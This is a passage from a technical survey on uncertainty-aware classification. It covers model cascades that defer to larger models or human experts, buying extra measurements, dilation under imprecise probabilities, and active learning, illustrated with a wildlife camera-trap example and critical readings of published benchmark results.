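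In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calibrate each model in this way and use the large model's accuracy on held-out cases as the threshold. If the large model is right about 92% of photographs, the small model answers only when its calibrated probability is at least 0.92. They prove that the small model's accuracy on the cases it keeps falls below the threshold by at most the average calibration error divided by the share of cases kept. If the average calibration error is 0.02 and the small model keeps half the photographs, its accuracy on them is at least 0.92 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.88.

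A weakness of this threshold is that it uses the large model's average accuracy, which can be higher than its accuracy on the photographs it is passed. In the survey of 1,000 photographs, the large model is right on only 76% of the deferred ones. If the small model has an 85% chance of being right about a photograph and the large model a 76% chance, the rule would still defer, which lowers the expected accuracy. To prove that a single threshold is close to optimal, Zhang and colleagues assume that the large model's error rate does not depend on the small model's confidence. Kotte's proof relies on a similar assumption.

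Zhang and colleagues also use the small model's prediction after a deferral. They check on held-out cases whether choosing the small model's prediction over the larger model's when the small model is more confident would correct more errors than it introduces. If so, the cascade combines both models' scores on deferred cases and gives more weight to the more confident model.

They tested this on camera-trap photographs from the iWildCam dataset, using an F1 score that counts rare species as much as common ones:

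| | Score on familiar data | Score on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 33.1 | 22.1 |
| Large model | 38.5 | 23.0 |
| Plain cascade | 38.2 | 23.1 |
| Calibrated cascade with combined scores | 39.2 | 26.1 |

The calibrated cascade used 56% of the large model's computation on familiar data and 64% on unfamiliar data, about the same as the plain cascade. The plain cascade roughly matched the large model, so the calibrated cascade's improvement over the large model probably comes mostly from combining the two models' scores. Even the best score on unfamiliar data is low, and many of those photographs would still need a person.

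Adding more models to a cascade has diminishing returns. On ImageNet photographs, a cascade of four models used 63% less computation than its large final model alone. A cascade of seven models, ending with the same large model, used more computation than the cascade of four and was slightly less accurate, because difficult photographs had to go through every stage.

Kotte uses isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from the small model's uncertainty score to its observed error rate. On 37,500 test queries, all the cascades met the same accuracy target, and their reported costs (with one run of the small model as 1) were:

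| | Reported cost | Cost including every run of the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | 2.08 | 2.61 |
| Conformal threshold | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| Learned threshold | 2.24 | 2.85 |
| Entropy threshold | 2.31 | 2.96 |
| Large model alone | 3.02 | 3.02 |

The reported costs leave out the small model's runs on deferred queries, although it has to process each query before its uncertainty can be measured. The second column includes these runs, using the deferral rates implied by the reported costs. The calibrated cascade then saves 13% compared with the large model, instead of the reported 31%.

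The comparison also doesn't show that calibration improves the choice of which cases to defer. Isotonic regression keeps the uncertainty scores in the same order, apart from ties, and the conformal method used the same scores before calibration. A threshold on either version could therefore produce nearly the same deferrals, so the difference between 2.08 and 2.18 must come mainly from where each method placed its threshold. Calibration of this kind makes a threshold easier to set and to reuse with another model, but it can't make the scores better at separating the small model's mistakes from its correct answers.

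A conformal method can instead aim for a guarantee about the whole cascade. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) develops a cascade in which the small model keeps a case only if its decision is consistent with what the large model would have predicted. The aim is to make the cascade as reliable as the large model while running the large model on only some cases. The thesis also uses the large model's outputs to build credal sets for the small one. This guarantee is relative to the large model, so it does not protect against errors that both models make. Like other conformal guarantees, it also depends on the calibration cases being similar to the new ones.

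### Training the small model for the cascade

To make the small model better at detecting its own mistakes, one has to change the model itself. Mitra and colleagues use a method called Gatekeeper, which fine-tunes the small model with the loss

α · (loss on cases it gets right) + (1 − α) · (loss on cases it gets wrong).

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, which raises the model's confidence in correct answers. The second part penalizes the distance between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which lowers the model's confidence where it errs.

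A low α puts more weight on being unsure. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a deferral score of 0 for random deferral and 1 for ideal deferral:

| | Accuracy | Deferral score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 75.2% | 0.674 |
| Cascade, α = 0.1 | 58.4% | 0.861 |
| Cascade, α = 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.743 |
| Cascade, α = 0.9 | 92.2% | 0.686 |
| Large model alone | 94.1% | – |

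The cascade with the best deferral score was the least accurate, even less accurate than the original small model. The most accurate cascade had a deferral score only slightly above the original model's. This suggests that the fine-tuning mainly traded accuracy for better deferral, at least with the fixed threshold of 0.7.

Mitra and colleagues report that the cascade reduced energy use tenfold on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But the cascade sent 79% of the clean images to the large model, so it should have used at least 79% of the energy needed to run that model on all of them. Their estimate for CIFAR-10 is more plausible, since the cascade deferred half the images and reduced energy use by about 40%.

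Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, train the classifiers and the deferral rule together. This lets each classifier specialize in the cases it will receive, which is also Mozannar and Sontag's argument for joint training with a human expert. The loss sums the classification losses at every stage, each weighted by the probability that the cascade stops there, and includes the costs of all the models used up to that point. Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and flexible enough models, minimizing this loss gives the best trade-off between errors and costs.

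With more than two models, the best decision at each stage depends on the later stages. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1, and the small model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a photograph. A medium model has a 28% chance of being wrong and running it adds 0.05 to the loss, while a large model has a 5% chance and adds another 0.10. The small model should defer, because going through the medium model to the large one has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, compared with 0.30 for stopping. Considering only the medium model would lead to the wrong decision, since its expected loss is 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33.

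### Corrupted inputs

All these methods use past cases to learn when to defer. Mitra and colleagues tested how a cascade trained on clean images handles noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded ones, and found three ways it can fail.

In the first, the large model is still useful, but the small model no longer defers the right cases. Noise lowered the cascade's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to about 58% or less, although the large model still classified about 84% of images correctly at the mildest noise level. The deferral score fell from 0.69 to 0.35.

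Sometimes the large model fails too. On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced the cascade's accuracy from 74% to about 10%, and both models did so badly that deferral made little difference.

The third occurred when images degraded gradually over a sequence of 30 frames. The small model deferred less often as its accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, the deferral rate dropped from 51% to 34–39%, and accuracy from 92% to 80–85%. The predictions also changed less from frame to frame, so the cascade appeared more stable. A wildlife camera whose lens slowly fogs up could produce the same pattern, and the survey's staff might take the falling deferral rate as a sign that the model was doing well.

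The opposite happened when Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages: under their rule, the models committed much less often. The difference may arise because a wrong passage is a different kind of problem from a noisy image. Nobody appears to have tested both methods on the same corrupted inputs.

### When more deferral lowers accuracy

Deferring more cases in response to these failures helps only if the large model is more accurate than the small one on the additional cases. Suppose the large model made 50 errors instead of 20 on the 750 photographs that the small model keeps. Deferring every photograph would then produce 110 errors, while the cascade would still produce 100.

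Zhang and colleagues tested a plain cascade that defers when the small model's top two options have similar scores. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the cascade was right 79.8% of the time while deferring about 47% of questions, compared with 79.1% when every question went to the large model. The cascade also beat the large model on three of the five other tasks, tied on one and lost on one.

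The differences were at most 1.5 percentage points, and the two models were fairly close in ability (the small one scored 75.9% on MMLU). When the larger model is much stronger, the small model is less likely to be right where the larger one is wrong, so deferring more cases would usually help. An operator can check this by running both models on held-out cases and measuring the cascade's accuracy at several deferral rates.

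### Adding a human expert as a third tier

The large model can pass cases it is unsure about to a person. Suppose it flags 80 of the 250 photographs it receives, and these include 45 of its 60 errors. If a biologist labels those 80 and gets 15% of them wrong, the system makes 40 errors at the first stage, 15 from the large model and 12 from the biologist, or 67 in total instead of 100. At a fee of 200 per photograph, the biologist's labelling costs 16,000, or about 485 for each error avoided.

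The 15% is probably too optimistic, since these photographs were already difficult for two models. If the biologist gets 40% of them wrong, the total is 87 errors, and each error avoided costs about 1,230. Either way, the 40 errors at the first stage remain, because those photographs never reach the large model or the biologist.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a system of this kind for answering questions. It calculates two numbers for each model's answer: the estimated chance that the answer is right, and how uncertain that estimate is. The decision rule is:

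1. If the small model's estimate is too uncertain, send the question straight to the human expert.
2. Otherwise, accept the small model's answer if its estimated chance of being right is above a threshold.
3. If it is not, ask the large model, and accept its answer unless its estimate is too uncertain.
4. Send the remaining questions to the expert.

The system aims to minimize the total risk,

P(a model answers and is wrong) + λ(c) · expected computing cost + λ(a) · P(the expert answers),

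where λ(c) and λ(a) set the price of computation and of the expert's time. The researchers set λ(a) to 0.1, so asking the expert costs a tenth as much as an error. The system adjusts its thresholds as it learns the correct answers to the questions it sent to the expert.

Fanconi and van der Schaar also let the large model check the small model's answer, which is cheaper than having it write its own. On easy science questions, checking gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra cost than switching to the large model. On harder science questions the figure was 38%, and on two sets of medical questions there was no clear benefit. On three of the four datasets, the full system had a lower total risk over 1,000 questions than either model used alone with the option to ask the expert.

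These results give little guidance on when to involve a person. No human expert took part, and the risk formula treats the expert as always correct. The version that the researchers give for adjusting the thresholds counts every question sent to the expert as an error, in addition to charging the fee, so under that version asking the expert would never be worthwhile.

Being able to skip the large model is useful, though. Moslem and Kelleher describe cascades that don't send the large model questions it is unlikely to solve. In a wildlife survey, if no model can identify the animal in a photograph, the photograph can go directly to a biologist who knows the area and may still recognize the animal.

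### If the large model is indeterminate too

The large model may also leave several classes open, which Hofman and colleagues' decalibration method or a conformal set can reveal without any retraining.

If neither model's prediction settles whether the animal is a wolf or a coyote, the next step again depends on the cause. Narrow intervals in both models suggest that the photograph is ambiguous, so new evidence is a better next step than a third model. If the large model's intervals are wide, an expert is the better choice.

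The two models may also leave different classes open. If the small model's set is "wolf or coyote" and the large model's set is "coyote or dog", it is safer to send the photograph to the biologist with all three classes open than to answer "coyote", the only class in both sets. If each set came from a conformal method with 90% coverage, the classes in both sets would be guaranteed to include the true one in only 80% of all cases, because each method can miss a different 10%. That percentage could be much lower among the deferred cases, which are harder than average. Undominated sets have no such guarantee.

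## Buying more information about the case in hand

When a photograph fits both wolf and coyote, a larger model or a biologist who sees only the same picture will not help much, but a further measurement of the animal might. Feature acquisition treats the available measurements as things to buy. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe the process mathematically. Its simplest version goes like this:

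1. For each measurement not yet taken, calculate the expected loss of the best answer after taking it, averaged over the possible results, and add the price.
2. If none of these totals is below the expected loss of answering now, stop and answer.
3. Otherwise, buy the measurement with the lowest total.
4. Update the class probabilities by Bayes' rule: multiply each class's probability by the chance of the observed result for that class, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1. Return to step 1.

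Measurements take money or time, and the loss has to be expressed in the same units, so someone must decide how much money or time an error is worth. The alternative, a fixed budget for each case, is easier to choose, but Aronsson and colleagues point out that some cases need measurements that exceed it.

With a credal set, the system does these calculations under every distribution in the set. It can also stop gathering information as soon as one class dominates the others, since the case is then no longer indeterminate.

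### What a size reading is worth

Suppose a sensor beside the trail reports "large" for 90% of wolves, 20% of coyotes and 50% of dogs, and "small" for the rest. For the photograph taken at dusk, the first network gives the three species probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. If the sensor reports "large", multiplying each probability by that species' chance of a "large" reading gives 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.080 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. These sum to 0.60, the overall chance of a "large" reading given this network's probabilities. Dividing each product by 0.60 gives updated probabilities of 0.83 for wolf, 0.13 for coyote and 0.04 for dog.

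| | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "large" | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Wolf, coyote, dog after "large" | 0.83, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.19, 0.08 | 0.83, 0.09, 0.08 |
| Wolf, coyote, dog after "small" | 0.14, 0.80, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.83, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.69, 0.14 |
| Expected error of "wolf" without the reading | 0.450 | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Expected error with the reading | 0.185 | 0.222 | 0.220 |
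| Reduction | 0.265 | 0.358 | 0.180 |

Wolf dominates both other classes if the reading is "large", and coyote does if it is "small", so either result settles the classification. The reading is worth at least 0.18 under every network and every average of them, so the survey should buy it at any price below that. At a price of 0.02, the total cost is at most 0.242, slightly less than the total of 0.25 for asking the biologist, whose fee is 0.10.

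The calculation assumes that, for a given species, the reading is independent of the image features the networks used. If their predictions already reflected the animal's size in the photograph, the update would count the same evidence twice.

After a measurement result of "small", coyote dominates, but the third network still gives a 31% chance that "coyote" is wrong. Another measurement could then be worth buying if it would change the answer often enough to justify its price.

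Other readings are less clearly worth buying. Suppose a colour camera reports "reddish" for 30% of wolves, 50% of coyotes and 40% of dogs. Compared with giving each network's best answer without the reading, this reduces the expected error by 0.035 under the first network and 0.044 under the second. It makes no difference under the third, where the best answer is "wolf" whatever the colour. At a price of 0.02, the reading is therefore worth buying under the first two networks but not the third. If the survey buys it anyway, "not reddish" leaves wolf dominant, but "reddish" leaves both wolf and coyote open.

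### Greedy scoring and looking ahead

The procedure above is greedy because it scores each measurement as if no other would follow. It can therefore undervalue a measurement that is useful only in combination with another.

Suppose wolf and coyote are equally likely. In the north of the survey area, size separates them perfectly and ear shape is useless, while in the south the reverse is true. Nobody noted where this photograph came from, but half of the photographs come from each area. Looking up the location, measuring size and measuring ear shape each cost 0.05. The best plan is to look up the location and then measure the feature that works there, for a total cost of 0.10 and no errors.

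The greedy procedure measures the size first, which lowers the expected error from 0.50 to 0.25. It never starts with the location, because knowing only the location leaves the two species equally likely. After the size measurement, neither the location nor the ears would by itself lower the expected error further, so the procedure stops at a total cost of 0.30.

Many greedy methods instead score measurements by information gain, the expected reduction in entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are). If it ignored prices, such a method would keep measuring in this example until it knew the species, which would take 2.5 measurements on average. In *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition*, Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if one feature reveals which of d others determines the class, greedy information gain needs 3 − 1/d measurements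 on average, while the best plan needs two.

They also object to using entropy as a score. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) have a lower entropy than (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), 0.693 compared with 0.819, even though the most likely answer is wrong 50% of the time in the first case and only 30% in the second. Information gain can therefore rank a reading that rules out dog above one that helps separate wolf from coyote.

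Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best policy's expected value if each measurement is expected never to hurt and to help less the more is already known. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) gives a medical example where this condition fails, in which a chest X-ray is informative only after an electrocardiogram. Aronsson and colleagues add that entropy can violate the condition even when the features are independent within each class.

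The alternative is to plan several measurements ahead. The value of a case is then the value of stopping now or of taking the best next measurement and making the best decisions afterwards, whichever is higher. The number of possible histories grows so quickly that exact planning is feasible only for small problems. For a survey with three possible measurements, each with two results, a program can calculate every branch. For larger problems, researchers use reinforcement learning to train a policy on fully measured cases, with a penalty for each feature it reveals and for each error.

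Norcliffe and colleagues propose a method that looks ahead without reinforcement learning. It trains an ordinary classifier on incomplete cases, samples many possible internal representations of the missing features, and gives priority to features that strongly affect the probabilities of the most likely classes. In their hardest synthetic test, the best possible policy needed 5 measurements to find all the relevant features. Their method needed 5.08, compared with 5.59 and 5.67 for two greedy methods, 5.85 and 8.20 for two reinforcement-learning methods, and 8.00 for measuring features in a fixed order.

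The advantage was often smaller on real data. In predicting which bank customers would buy a product, the new method scored 0.919 and a fixed order scored 0.909 (1 is a perfect ranking). The choice of method mattered more in locating tumours from DNA data. The better reinforcement-learning method had an average accuracy of 0.838 and the best greedy method had 0.805, and the new method beat both.

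*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison that does not include Norcliffe and colleagues' method. It introduces a synthetic dataset in which one feature reveals which block of other features is informative. With three blocks and no noise, the greedy policy needs 5.69 measurements on average, while the best policy needs 3.25. With five blocks, the greedy policy needs 8.94 and the best policy still needs 3.25.

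Even on this dataset, learning to look ahead was difficult. Of the four methods whose choices Schütz and colleagues plotted, only one consistently bought the revealing feature, and it did not always buy it first. The reinforcement-learning methods often varied a lot between runs. Greedy methods were often among the best on real data and took much less time to train. However, a look-ahead method without reinforcement learning did better on a clinical-trial dataset and on clothing images. On three datasets, including one on diabetes, buying the same features for every case was among the best options.

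Greedy scoring therefore seems a sensible default when there are many measurements, as long as someone first checks for features like the location, which are useless alone but determine what to measure next. None of the methods compared here used a credal set.

### Another kind of data or more training examples

Hoarau and colleagues' procedure is to acquire another kind of data about a case when aleatoric uncertainty is larger, and to label similar training examples when epistemic uncertainty is larger. In one of their measures, which uses an ensemble, total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged distribution, and aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of their individual distributions. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two.

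For the photograph at dusk, the total uncertainty is 1.30 bits, of which 1.28 are aleatoric and 0.02 epistemic. The procedure would therefore request more data about the animal, which is a good choice if the size sensor is available. But wolf and coyote both remain possible because the networks disagree, and this measure barely reflects that disagreement. The epistemic part would exceed the aleatoric part only if the networks strongly contradicted each other. For example, two networks that gave wolf probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, with coyote as the only alternative, would produce 0.71 bits of epistemic and 0.29 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. Hoarau and colleagues assume the two parts are directly comparable, which they call a reasonable default.

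They prove that adding a kind of data can never increase the true aleatoric uncertainty on average, and that the epistemic part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows, provided the model's estimates concentrate at the usual rate. They then compared eight ways of measuring the two parts. These are the numbers of test insects, out of 4,000, that three of the methods left unresolved after training on 20,000 examples, sorted by the larger kind of uncertainty:

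| | Photograph only: epistemic | Photograph only: aleatoric | With location: epistemic | With location: aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 1,143 | 2,576 | 328 | 3,345 |
| Bayesian neural network | 305 | 3,539 | 1,093 | 2,568 |
| Nearest neighbours | 41 | 3,672 | 2 | 3,133 |

If the methods separated the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, adding the location would mainly reduce the aleatoric counts. With the ensemble, the total number of unresolved insects hardly changed, from 3,719 to 3,673, but about 800 moved from the epistemic group to the aleatoric one. With the Bayesian network, the aleatoric count fell by almost 1,000 and the epistemic count more than tripled. For many of the same insects, using the two methods would have meant seeking different kinds of additional information. The results also depended on the formula used to measure uncertainty. With variance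 instead of entropy, the Bayesian network's epistemic count for photographs fell from 305 to 20.

The hospital records fit the theory better. Among about 18,000 test patients, the ensemble left 13,270 cases unresolved for aleatoric reasons when it had only basic patient data. Blood tests reduced this to 6,089 and microbiological cultures to 4,132. The epistemic count rose from 4 to 164 and then 423, as expected when a model has more features to learn from the same number of patients. However, the accuracy requirement was low, because no model could reach 95% and the researchers set the coverage target at 50%.

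Neither dataset supports using the label "aleatoric" or "epistemic" alone to decide what information to acquire. A more direct test is to take held-out cases with complete data, hide one kind of data, and count how many indeterminate predictions become determinate when it is restored.

### Dilation

Under a single distribution, new information cannot increase the expected error, because one can ignore it. With a credal set, an observation can widen the interval for a class no matter what the result is, an effect called dilation.

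Two coins are enough to produce it. The first is fair. The second lands heads with a probability p that could be anything from 0 to 1, and the tosses are independent. Someone tosses both and reveals only whether they match:

P(match) = ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

P(first coin heads | match) = (½ · p) / ½ = p

P(first coin heads | no match) = (½ · (1 − p)) / ½ = 1 − p

Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the last two probabilities could be too. The probability that the first coin landed heads is exactly 0.5 before the announcement. Afterwards it is the whole interval from 0 to 1, whether or not the coins matched.

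Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993 and characterized the sets of probabilities prone to it. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes dilation as a uniform loss of precision.

A badly understood sensor can do the same to a photograph. Suppose all three networks give wolf a probability of 0.60 and coyote 0.40, so wolf dominates. A new thermal sensor reads "warm" for a share r of wolves and 1 − r of coyotes, but nobody has tested it, and r could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. After "warm", the probability of wolf is

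0.6r / (0.6r + 0.4(1 − r)),

which ranges from 0.27 to 0.86. After "cool", it has the same range, with the ends corresponding to the opposite values of r. Either reading therefore reopens a case that was closed.

Suppose asking the biologist incurs a total loss of 0.50. Without the sensor reading, the worst-case rule (Γ-maximin) chooses "wolf", for an expected loss of 0.40. After either possible reading, the worst-case loss of "wolf" is 0.73, so the rule chooses to ask the biologist and the survey incurs a loss of 0.50. A system that accounted for this in advance would accept up to 0.10 of additional loss to keep the sensor switched off.

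### Whether free evidence can be bad

Paying to avoid evidence is irrational for someone with a single probability distribution. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) explains why. Someone who sees the evidence can choose the best option for each possible result, instead of the one option that is best on average over all of them, and the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum of the averages.

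Their example of how this fails with a credal set uses two urns of ten marbles each. Together the urns contain ten black and ten white marbles, but nobody knows how they are divided. A fair coin decides which urn the marble comes from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so its expected value is 1. But for someone who learns which urn was chosen, the probability of black could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anywhere from −1 to 3. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would then refuse the bet and get 0, so they would pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn it was.

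One reply is that learning is worthwhile under every distribution in the set, since Good's theorem applies to each separately. Bradley and Steele answer by comparing the set to a committee. One member thinks the first urn is all black and another thinks it is all white. Each would want the information if they alone placed the bet afterwards. But the committee decides together, and if it uses the worst-case rule, both members can foresee that it will refuse the bet. The same problem arises with the thermal sensor. Acting on the reading would cut the expected error from 0.40 to 0.20 whether r is 0.8 or 0.2, but the two values require opposite answers.

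Another reply is that the worst-case rule is at fault. Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that rejects an option only if another beats it under every distribution, which is how dominance works for classes. Under this rule, the committee may either bet or not bet after learning which urn it was. The member who thinks the first urn is all black therefore values learning at anything from −0.5 to 1.5, depending on what the committee does later. Betting without learning is worth 1 minus any payment to avoid the information. If the payment is small, this value falls inside that range, so neither choice is ruled out. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it may permit it. They also note that, according to earlier work, no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

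Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, offers a different defence. He proves that a credal set satisfying a regularity condition defers, in a sense he calls S-Trust, to the set that results from updating it on the evidence. People with imprecise probabilities can therefore value evidence even if they sometimes choose not to look at it. The result makes their attitude to evidence more coherent, but it doesn't prevent the loss from the thermal sensor.

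A system can prevent that loss by fixing its response to each reading in advance and comparing complete plans by their worst cases. The plan "answer 'wolf' whatever the sensor reads" has an expected loss of 0.40 for every value of r, so it beats asking the biologist. Free evidence can never raise the lowest worst-case loss, because the system can always choose a plan that ignores the reading. But the system must keep to its plan even after a "warm" reading, which raises the worst-case loss of "wolf" to 0.73. A program can be made to do this, though a person might abandon the plan.

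### When to expect dilation

Under each distribution, the probability of a class before a reading is an average of its probabilities after the possible results. If a result lowers the lower end of the interval and raises the upper end, one distribution must treat that result as evidence against the class and another must treat it as evidence in favour. Dilation therefore requires the distributions to disagree about whether a result supports the class.

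The size sensor can't cause dilation for the photograph at dusk, because "large" raises the probability of wolf and lowers those of coyote and dog under every network. The interval for dog widens from 0.05–0.10 to about 0.06–0.14 after "small", but this is not dilation because it narrows after "large". With two classes and an agreed error rate for the sensor, dilation is impossible however much the networks disagree about the species.

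The risk is highest with a new sensor, a sensor moved to a different population, or a report that two sources agree when the reliability of one is unknown. Repeating the measurement may not help. If readings are independent for a given species, two "warm" readings in a row would widen wolf's interval to 0.09–0.96. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that, in certain models, dilation can persist even as data grows without limit.

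Missing readings can also widen the interval. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, study what to conclude when nobody knows why a value is missing. Suppose the size sensor returns nothing. If failures are equally likely for large and small animals, the first network's probability of wolf stays at 0.55. If the sensor might fail only on small animals, or only on large ones, the probability could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.83. The choice between wolf and coyote is then indeterminate even with a single network.

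Dilation does not always affect the decision. De Cooman and Zaffalon discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another door to reveal a goat. If the host's habits are unknown, the probability that the car is behind the contestant's door widens from one third to the interval from 0 to one half, whichever door the host opens. The probability that it is behind the remaining door is therefore at least one half, so switching is never worse than staying.

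Before adding a measurement, an operator can compute the class intervals for every possible result and check whether they all become wider. If they do, the money is better spent on learning how the measurement's results relate to the classes. For example, testing the thermal sensor on known wolves and coyotes might show that r is close to 0.8. A "warm" reading would then favour wolf and a "cool" one coyote, and the expected error would fall from 0.40 to about 0.20.

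## Collecting labelled examples so that fewer cases stay open

Labelling more training photographs can help identify every later animal, whereas a second photograph or a genetic test helps with only one. New labels seldom help with the animal currently awaiting identification, because someone has to collect them and retrain the model first. One exception is the island where nobody knows which species lives there, since identifying one animal would also identify the one in the photograph. Another is a model that needs no retraining, such as TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that takes labelled examples as part of its input. Hofman and colleagues used the epistemic uncertainty from their decalibration method to choose which examples to give it.

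Suppose a survey has labelled six wolf photographs and four coyote photographs that resemble a new one, and the model treats all ten as having the same probability of wolf. The best estimate of that probability is 0.60. A probability of 0.50 has a relative likelihood of 0.82, which is above the threshold α = 0.15, so it stays in the credal set and both classes stay open. After 100 photographs in the same proportions, the relative likelihood of 0.50 falls to 0.13, so wolf dominates coyote. Predicting "wolf" would still be wrong 40% of the time. If such photographs showed wolves and coyotes equally often, more labels would usually leave both classes open.

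### The active-learning loop

Active learning aims to get the most out of a limited labelling budget. It starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Score each example in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
3. Ask an expert to label the example with the highest score, or a batch of the highest.
4. Add the new labels to the training data and return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

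The score is usually a measure of uncertainty. Margin sampling picks the example with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. Other rankings use the total uncertainty or only its epistemic part, based on entropy as in the earlier calculation for the photograph at dusk. A credal classifier can also count the undominated classes. Here are four photographs, with the entropies in bits:

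| | Probabilities of wolf, coyote and dog | Margin | Total | Epistemic | Undominated classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | The original three networks | 0.12 | 1.30 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Silhouette | All three: (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| Rare coat | Two: (0.95, 0.04, 0.01); one: (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Half-hidden animal | All three: (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0 | 1 |

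Margin sampling would rank the silhouette first for labelling, total uncertainty the photograph at dusk, and epistemic uncertainty the rare coat. All three have the same number of undominated classes.

A graded score can break such ties. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) describe one for two classes in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*. The score is the larger of two ratios: the lowest ratio of wolf's probability to coyote's in the credal set, and the lowest ratio of coyote's to wolf's. A score above 1 means that one class dominates, so the photograph with the lowest score is furthest from being settled. The scores are 0.46 for the rare coat, 0.84 for dusk, 1 for the silhouette and 1.11 for the half-hidden animal.

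They trace this approach to *Active learning by the naive credal classifier* (Antonucci, Corani and Bernaschina, 2012), which bases two active-learning methods on an existing extension of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to credal sets. The two methods performed about as well as active learning with ordinary naive Bayes, or slightly better.

### The argument for epistemic uncertainty

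Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019) argued in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* that labels are most useful where the model lacks knowledge. If a photograph has two labelled neighbours, a wolf and a coyote, the estimated probability of wolf is 0.50. A second photograph with fifty labelled neighbours of each species gets the same estimate. Margin sampling treats the two photographs alike, but another label could change the first estimate a lot and would barely affect the second.

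Their measure captures the difference. For each possible probability of wolf, it takes the smaller of that probability's relative likelihood and its lead over the probability of coyote. The support for wolf is the highest of these values, and the support for coyote is calculated the same way. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, and aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger. With one neighbour of each species, the epistemic score is 0.62 and the aleatoric score is 0.38. With fifty of each, they are 0.18 and 0.82.

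Nguyen and colleagues tested this on eight two-class datasets with between 197 and 1,372 examples. With a classifier that looks at nearby examples, ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the best results and ranking by aleatoric uncertainty the worst, with random selection and ordinary uncertainty sampling in between. The improvement over ordinary uncertainty sampling was small but fairly consistent. Results were similar with decision trees, but with logistic regression the epistemic and ordinary rankings performed about equally well. They suggest this may be because logistic regression assumes a linear relation, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears after a few labels.

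### The 2026 benchmark

A much larger comparison from November 2026, which Hofman and colleagues ran with their *probly* library, suggests the opposite. It used a table of handwritten letters in 26 classes, a synthetic table with five classes, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The loop started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 per round, for ten rounds on the letters and nine on CIFAR-10. For the synthetic data, the paper gives a budget of 11,000 labels in the main text but 1,600 in the appendix.

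The score is the model's average accuracy over all rounds. The credal wrapper in this table is an ensemble of ten networks that keeps only the interval for each class:

| | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, random selection | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| One network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble, total | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
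| Credal wrapper, epistemic | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Credal wrapper, total | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |
| Decalibration, epistemic | 0.944 | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| Decalibration, total | 0.944 | 0.857 | 0.813 |

The fairest comparison of rankings is between two rows that use the same kind of model. On the synthetic data, ranking by total uncertainty did better than ranking by epistemic uncertainty, by 0.074 with the ensemble and by about 0.02 to 0.03 with the two credal methods. On the other datasets, the two rankings were usually close.

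Hofman and colleagues write that no method beat the single network with margin sampling on the two tables, but in their results a few methods beat it on the letters by up to 0.004. The best result on both tables, 0.971 and 0.893, came from margin sampling with label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels and can't represent epistemic uncertainty. On the synthetic data, no ensemble, Bayesian or credal method beat a single network with randomly chosen labels.

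The ensembles clearly performed best on CIFAR-10, but mainly because an ensemble predicts better than a single network. Even with examples selected at random, they performed as well as the single network with margin sampling.

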